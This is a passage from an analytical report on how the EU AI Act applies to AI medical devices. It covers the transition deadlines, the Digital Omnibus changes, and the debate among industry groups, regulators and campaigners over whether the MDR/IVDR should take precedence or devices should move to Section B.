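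The exception applies only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, other parties have no access to the sensitive data, and the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias. More importantly, the exception still covers only detecting and correcting bias. Apart from this and a provision for supervised test environments, the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected. A company that wants a million scans to train a network is in much the same legal position as the one MedTech Europe described in 2021.

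### The transition period

The proposal gave companies 24 months to prepare. MedTech Europe wanted at least 48, which it told the Commission was the time needed for "the entire ecosystem to be ready and compliant", MedTech Dive reported. The association could cite the MDR's four-year transition as a precedent. The Commission, however, thought careful developers already did what the AI requirements called for, and device manufacturers were used to documented risk management and outside audits. A longer transition would also give companies more years to sell AI devices without meeting the Act's requirements on bias, logging and human oversight.

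The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the official text of the AI Act, set a general application date and a later one for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus then postponed the later date by a year.

| Event | Date | Time since entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | |
| General date of application | 2 August 2026 | 24 months |
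| Original date for high-risk AI in devices | 2 August 2027 | 36 months |
| Current date for high-risk AI in devices | 2 August 2028 | 48 months |
| Date that MedTech Europe requested in August 2025 | 2 August 2029 | 60 months |

Manufacturers therefore have the 48 months that the association wanted in 2021, but this doesn't show that its request had any effect. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing problems that arose after the Act's adoption, when standards, guidance and national authorities were late. In August 2025, MedTech Europe asked for a later date, 2 August 2029, for largely the same reasons. That October, BVMed called for at least 24 more months, which would also have led to August 2029, but the legislators granted only 12.

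In its comment on the political agreement behind the Digital Omnibus, MedTech Europe (2026) described the delay as one of its key recommendations and said that the date for AI in products had moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2028. But Article 6(1), the provision that makes devices high-risk, was originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, so the delay for devices was one year, not two. The mistake is understandable, because most of the high-risk requirements formally applied from 2026 and Recital 40 of the Digital Omnibus gives 2 August 2026 as the initial date for the high-risk obligations.

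A less noticed change may help some manufacturers more than the extra year. The AI Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. In 2025 MDCG interpreted "on the market" as applying to each individual unit, so a company that kept building the same scanner after the deadline would have had to make the new units comply. Under recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the cut-off date can keep selling identical units without further certification under the AI Act.

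Exempt devices must still meet the MDR or IVDR, but a mammogram reader launched shortly before the cut-off could stay on sale for years without an assessment of its training data under the AI Act. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Some manufacturers may therefore put off improvements to older products, including ones that would make them more accurate.

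## Whether the medical device regulations should take precedence

In the summary of its August 2021 response, MedTech Europe asked legislators to prevent duplication and conflicts between the AI Act and the device regulations. It did not ask for the MDR and IVDR to prevail where the laws overlap. Others in the industry later demanded this, and in December 2025 the Commission went further and proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B. The change is not yet law, but it probably survived a vote in the European Parliament's health committee on 3 December 2026.

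### Alignment, precedence and Section B

In 2021 the association complained that the proposal's obligations were "thematically similar" to those in the MDR and IVDR but differed in detail, which could lead to "complex interpretation issues". The MDR and the AI Act both require risk management, for instance, but a manufacturer whose process satisfied the MDR could not be sure that it also satisfied the AI Act. MedTech Europe wanted the legislators to resolve such differences and no longer asked them to exclude devices altogether.

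In its key messages of December 2022, MedTech Europe again called for alignment and did not mention precedence. It warned that "another regulatory layer" could upset a well-balanced system, and it objected to the diverging risk classes and misaligned market surveillance arrangements. It also said that a sound general law on AI could help innovation by making the rules clearer.

If the AI Act had been aligned with the Medical Device Regulation, a company making AI software to read mammograms would still have had to follow both laws, but their definitions and procedures would have matched. The company could then have used one risk file and one round of tests to comply with both.

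Under a rule of precedence, the MDR alone would govern any matter that both laws regulate. A manufacturer could disregard the AI Act's article on risk management, but it would still have to build in automatic logs because the MDR has no equivalent rule. It would be hard to decide when two provisions regulate the same matter. For example, the MDR requires clinical data that represent a device's intended patients, and the AI Act requires representative training data. A manufacturer might argue that the MDR's rule covers both. A regulator could reply that the MDR's rule is about proving that the finished device works, while the AI Act's is about how developers build it.

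Moving devices to Section B would exempt them from all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those with no counterpart in the MDR. Under Article 2(2), little of the Act applies to Section B products beyond the rule that classifies them as high-risk. Until the Commission writes equivalent rules into device law, manufacturers would have no specific duty to keep logs or examine training data for bias.

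| Remedy | Duties in both laws, such as risk management | Duties only in the AI Act, such as automatic logs |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Both laws apply, and one process can satisfy them | The AI Act applies directly |
| Precedence | Only the MDR or IVDR applies | The AI Act applies directly |
| Move to Section B | Only the MDR or IVDR applies | They apply only if the Commission writes them into the device rules |

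### The case for relying on the device rules

The industry's best argument is that the medical device rules require clinical evidence that a product works for its medical purpose, and the AI Act does not. A neural network could meet the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and documentation without improving anyone's treatment. If the Medical Device Regulation already covers what matters most to patients, a second law may mainly add cost and delay.

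The trade association COCIR set out this position in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation*, published in May 2021. It saw "no need for novel regulatory frameworks" for AI in devices, because the MDR and IVDR, together with the GDPR, already ensured that such products were safe and performed well. It thought manufacturers needed practical guidance and better technical standards. It wanted a revised standard to require manufacturers to describe how far people can control a device and whether it keeps learning in use. For devices that keep learning, it recommended a protocol that fixes the permitted changes in advance, which the notified body would assess with the rest of the file. The AI Act's rule on planned changes works in much the same way.

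COCIR also argued that the existing law was adequate because AI had been present in medical devices for decades, "safely and effectively". This evidence is weaker than it seems because COCIR counted expert systems and optimisation methods as AI, and we can infer little from their record about neural networks trained on patients' scans.

It had a better example on human oversight. A robot for eye surgery may have to act faster and more precisely than a surgeon can, so it may be safer to review the robot's performance afterwards than to let the surgeon intervene in real time. MedTech Europe likewise warned in 2022 that oversight "must not become undue human interference" and could even cause some devices to malfunction. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, and a compulsory stop button could increase them. But Article 14 of the proposal required the ability to intervene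 only "as appropriate to the circumstances", and under the adopted version a stop function must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Better drafting could deal with this conflict without a rule of precedence.

The industry could also point to the treatment of cars. Tietjen, von Woedtke and Schwind (2021), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, observed that medical devices, unlike autonomous driving, had long had a comprehensive EU framework. Yet the Commission put cars in Section B and devices in Section A, because it sorted the laws by their legal design and carmakers need approval from an authority under a separate system. As a result, a sector with established rules for software got less deference than one still developing them.

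BVMed, the German association, described a more direct conflict in its position paper of 2 August 2021. Article 67 of the proposal allowed authorities to order corrective action, up to a recall, against an AI system that complied with the Act but still presented a risk. BVMed argued that the MDR's existing procedures for dangerous devices weigh the harm a device may do against the harm to patients who would lose access to it, and that Article 67 did not. It also saw a contradiction between Article 67 and Article 24 of the MDR, which stops member states from restricting devices that comply with that regulation. BVMed concluded that manufacturers should have no additional duties where the MDR already meets or exceeds the AI Act's minimum requirements.

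By October 2025, BVMed was asking the Commission to reaffirm that the MDR takes precedence as *lex specialis* and to integrate overlapping duties into MDR procedures. It relied on a new Article 8(2)(a) that the European Parliament had suggested during the negotiations on the AI Act. Under that provision, AI-specific requirements missing from the MDR would still have applied to devices. BVMed accepted this, which is hard to reconcile with COCIR's view that the device rules are adequate on their own.

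### The case for applying the AI Act as well

In 2021 the Commission considered a sector-by-sector approach before choosing a single general law. In its explanatory memorandum, it said that the AI Act would cover safety risks specific to AI, while the product laws would ensure the overall safety of the final product. If that division is right, the two sets of rules mostly complement each other, and precedence would rarely matter.

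Bias is the clearest example of a risk that the MDR covers in little detail. BVMed argued in a 2021 paper that a biased device should not be ruled out from the start as long as it reliably detects a heart attack or Alzheimer's disease. But a device can perform well overall and still fail seriously in one group of patients. Software that reads mammograms could find 92% of the tumours in most women but only 75% in a group that accounts for one tumour in eight, and it would still find about 90% overall. A notified body could notice the difference under the MDR if the clinical study was large enough and reported results by group. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for the cause earlier, in the training data. COCIR lists minimising bias among the MDR's existing requirements, but the MDR has no rules on how to examine training data.

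The AI Act and the MDR also differ on fundamental rights. BVMed objected that Article 67 of the AI Act covered risks to these rights as well, so a breach of privacy law could in theory lead to action against a medically safe device. Supporters of the AI Act see this broader coverage as a reason to have it. The MDR equips authorities to deal with a device that injures patients, but it is much less useful when a device works as intended and treats some patients unfairly.

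The AI Act also imposes duties on hospitals, while the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, importers and distributors. For example, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign trained staff to oversee it and keep the logs it controls. Giving the MDR precedence would leave these duties in place, but moving it to Section B would end them unless new rules took their place.

Industry groups often say that two sets of rules will slow innovation. Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that different standards for different sectors would create legal uncertainty and could themselves delay the use of AI in health care, because people will adopt these systems only if they trust them. This is plausible, although manufacturers already face uncertainty from the overlap between the two laws.

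Organisations that test products also want the AI Act to cover devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, demanded this in an open letter with three other associations, two of them for notified bodies, according to the German dental news outlet ZWP online. The four associations feared a large drop in safety if the legislators passed the MDR/IVDR revision unchanged. Their members earn money from assessments, so they have a direct interest in opposing plans to reduce them. That interest is weaker on Section B because notified bodies would still assess the same devices under the MDR, although checking AI requirements is also paid work.

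### Section A in the 2024 Act and the Digital Omnibus

The legislators sided with the Commission in 2024. They kept the MDR and IVDR in Section A, and Article 8(2) of the adopted Act makes providers responsible for full compliance with both sets of rules, though it lets them use their existing procedures. Recital 64 names medical devices as products whose own law does not deal with risks specific to AI, and calls for a "simultaneous and complementary application" of the laws. The adopted text does not include the Parliament's idea for a stronger role for sector law. MedTech Europe had obtained some alignment, but by August 2025 it was warning that "two complex product frameworks in parallel" could delay patients' access to new technology.

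The Digital Omnibus on AI reopened the question. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament were considering compromise amendments from two committees. The amendments would have deleted Section A and moved medical devices to Section B. Health Action International objected that AI devices would keep the label "high-risk" but "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations".

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* describes the Parliament's eventual position in almost the opposite way. According to the association, the safeguards on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging "remain intact", and specialised notified bodies would check them within the MDR and IVDR procedures. The association, which had complained in 2022 about another regulatory layer, even said there had been "a real risk" that the Omnibus would strip away AI-specific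 obligations in the name of simplification.

The two organisations disagree mainly about what the device rules would contain after a move to Section B. Health Action International was right that the move would remove the AI Act's duties for devices and leave only the high-risk label. MedTech Europe seems to have assumed that manufacturers would then have the same duties under device law. Patients would lose little if the Commission added equivalent requirements there in time. If the requirements were weaker or took years to write, the label would mean as little as Health Action International feared.

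The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that exempted machinery but not medical devices, so the MDR and IVDR stayed in Section A. The legislators may have been content to leave devices to the MDR/IVDR revision, where the Commission had already proposed moving the two regulations out of Section A. Wery (2026), in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle*, listed the removal of double regulation among the main elements of the deal. Devices get more modest relief through a mechanism for limiting requirements that duplicate those in the sector's own law.

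This is closer to precedence than anything in the 2024 Act, but its value depends on what counts as a duplicate. The rules on risk management, quality management and monitoring after sale are good candidates, while those on logs and training data are poor ones because the MDR has few equivalent requirements. The Parliament approved the deal in June and said in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the changes maintained the law's main provisions and its risk-based approach.

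### The proposed move to Section B

The aims of the MDR/IVDR revision go well beyond AI. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it followed an evaluation of the device regulations that found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients. A European Parliament summary puts the expected savings at €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs. Those figures cover the whole package and do not isolate what manufacturers would save on AI. Article 4 of the proposal changes the AI Act by amending Annex I.

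ZVEI (2026), the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, fully supports the reform because manufacturers would find the entire conformity assessment procedure for AI devices in the MDR, which should prevent contradictions and double regulation. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) describes the reform as *lex specialis* treatment that maintains AI-specific requirements for data governance, robustness and human oversight. Saying that it maintains them is optimistic, because under Section B these requirements depend on rules that the Commission still has to adopt, whereas they would continue to apply automatically under a rule of precedence.

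The German Medical Association (2026) addressed this gap in July, saying that if the Parliament and the Council keep the amendment, the change must not take effect until the planned acts on AI in medical devices, and on the deployment of AI systems, are in force. Otherwise neither the AI Act nor its replacement would apply for a period, which would create legal uncertainty and reduce patient safety. The condition seems reasonable and would burden the industry little. Manufacturers would still get a single set of rules, though later, and would know its content before the old requirements lapsed.

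In September, as EU health ministers began meeting in Dublin, the TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act as part of the MDR reform. The association has a point about procedure, because the Parliament and the Council had just decided in the Omnibus to keep devices in Section A, and the reform would reverse that decision through a law mostly about other things.

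The Parliament's health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes. On the day of the vote, the TÜV-Verband criticised the committee for missing an opportunity and warned that exceptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. These accounts suggest that the committee kept some form of the move to Section B, but they do not show whether it attached a condition like the one the German Medical Association wanted.

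After the committee's vote, the Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a common text and both adopt it before the law changes. Meanwhile, manufacturers have to prepare for the August 2028 deadline. If the move to Section B takes effect before then, the AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply to devices directly, and companies that have already built the necessary logs and bias checks will have to find out whether device law requires the same ones. If it takes effect later, manufacturers will have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk requirements first and then switch to whatever replaces them.
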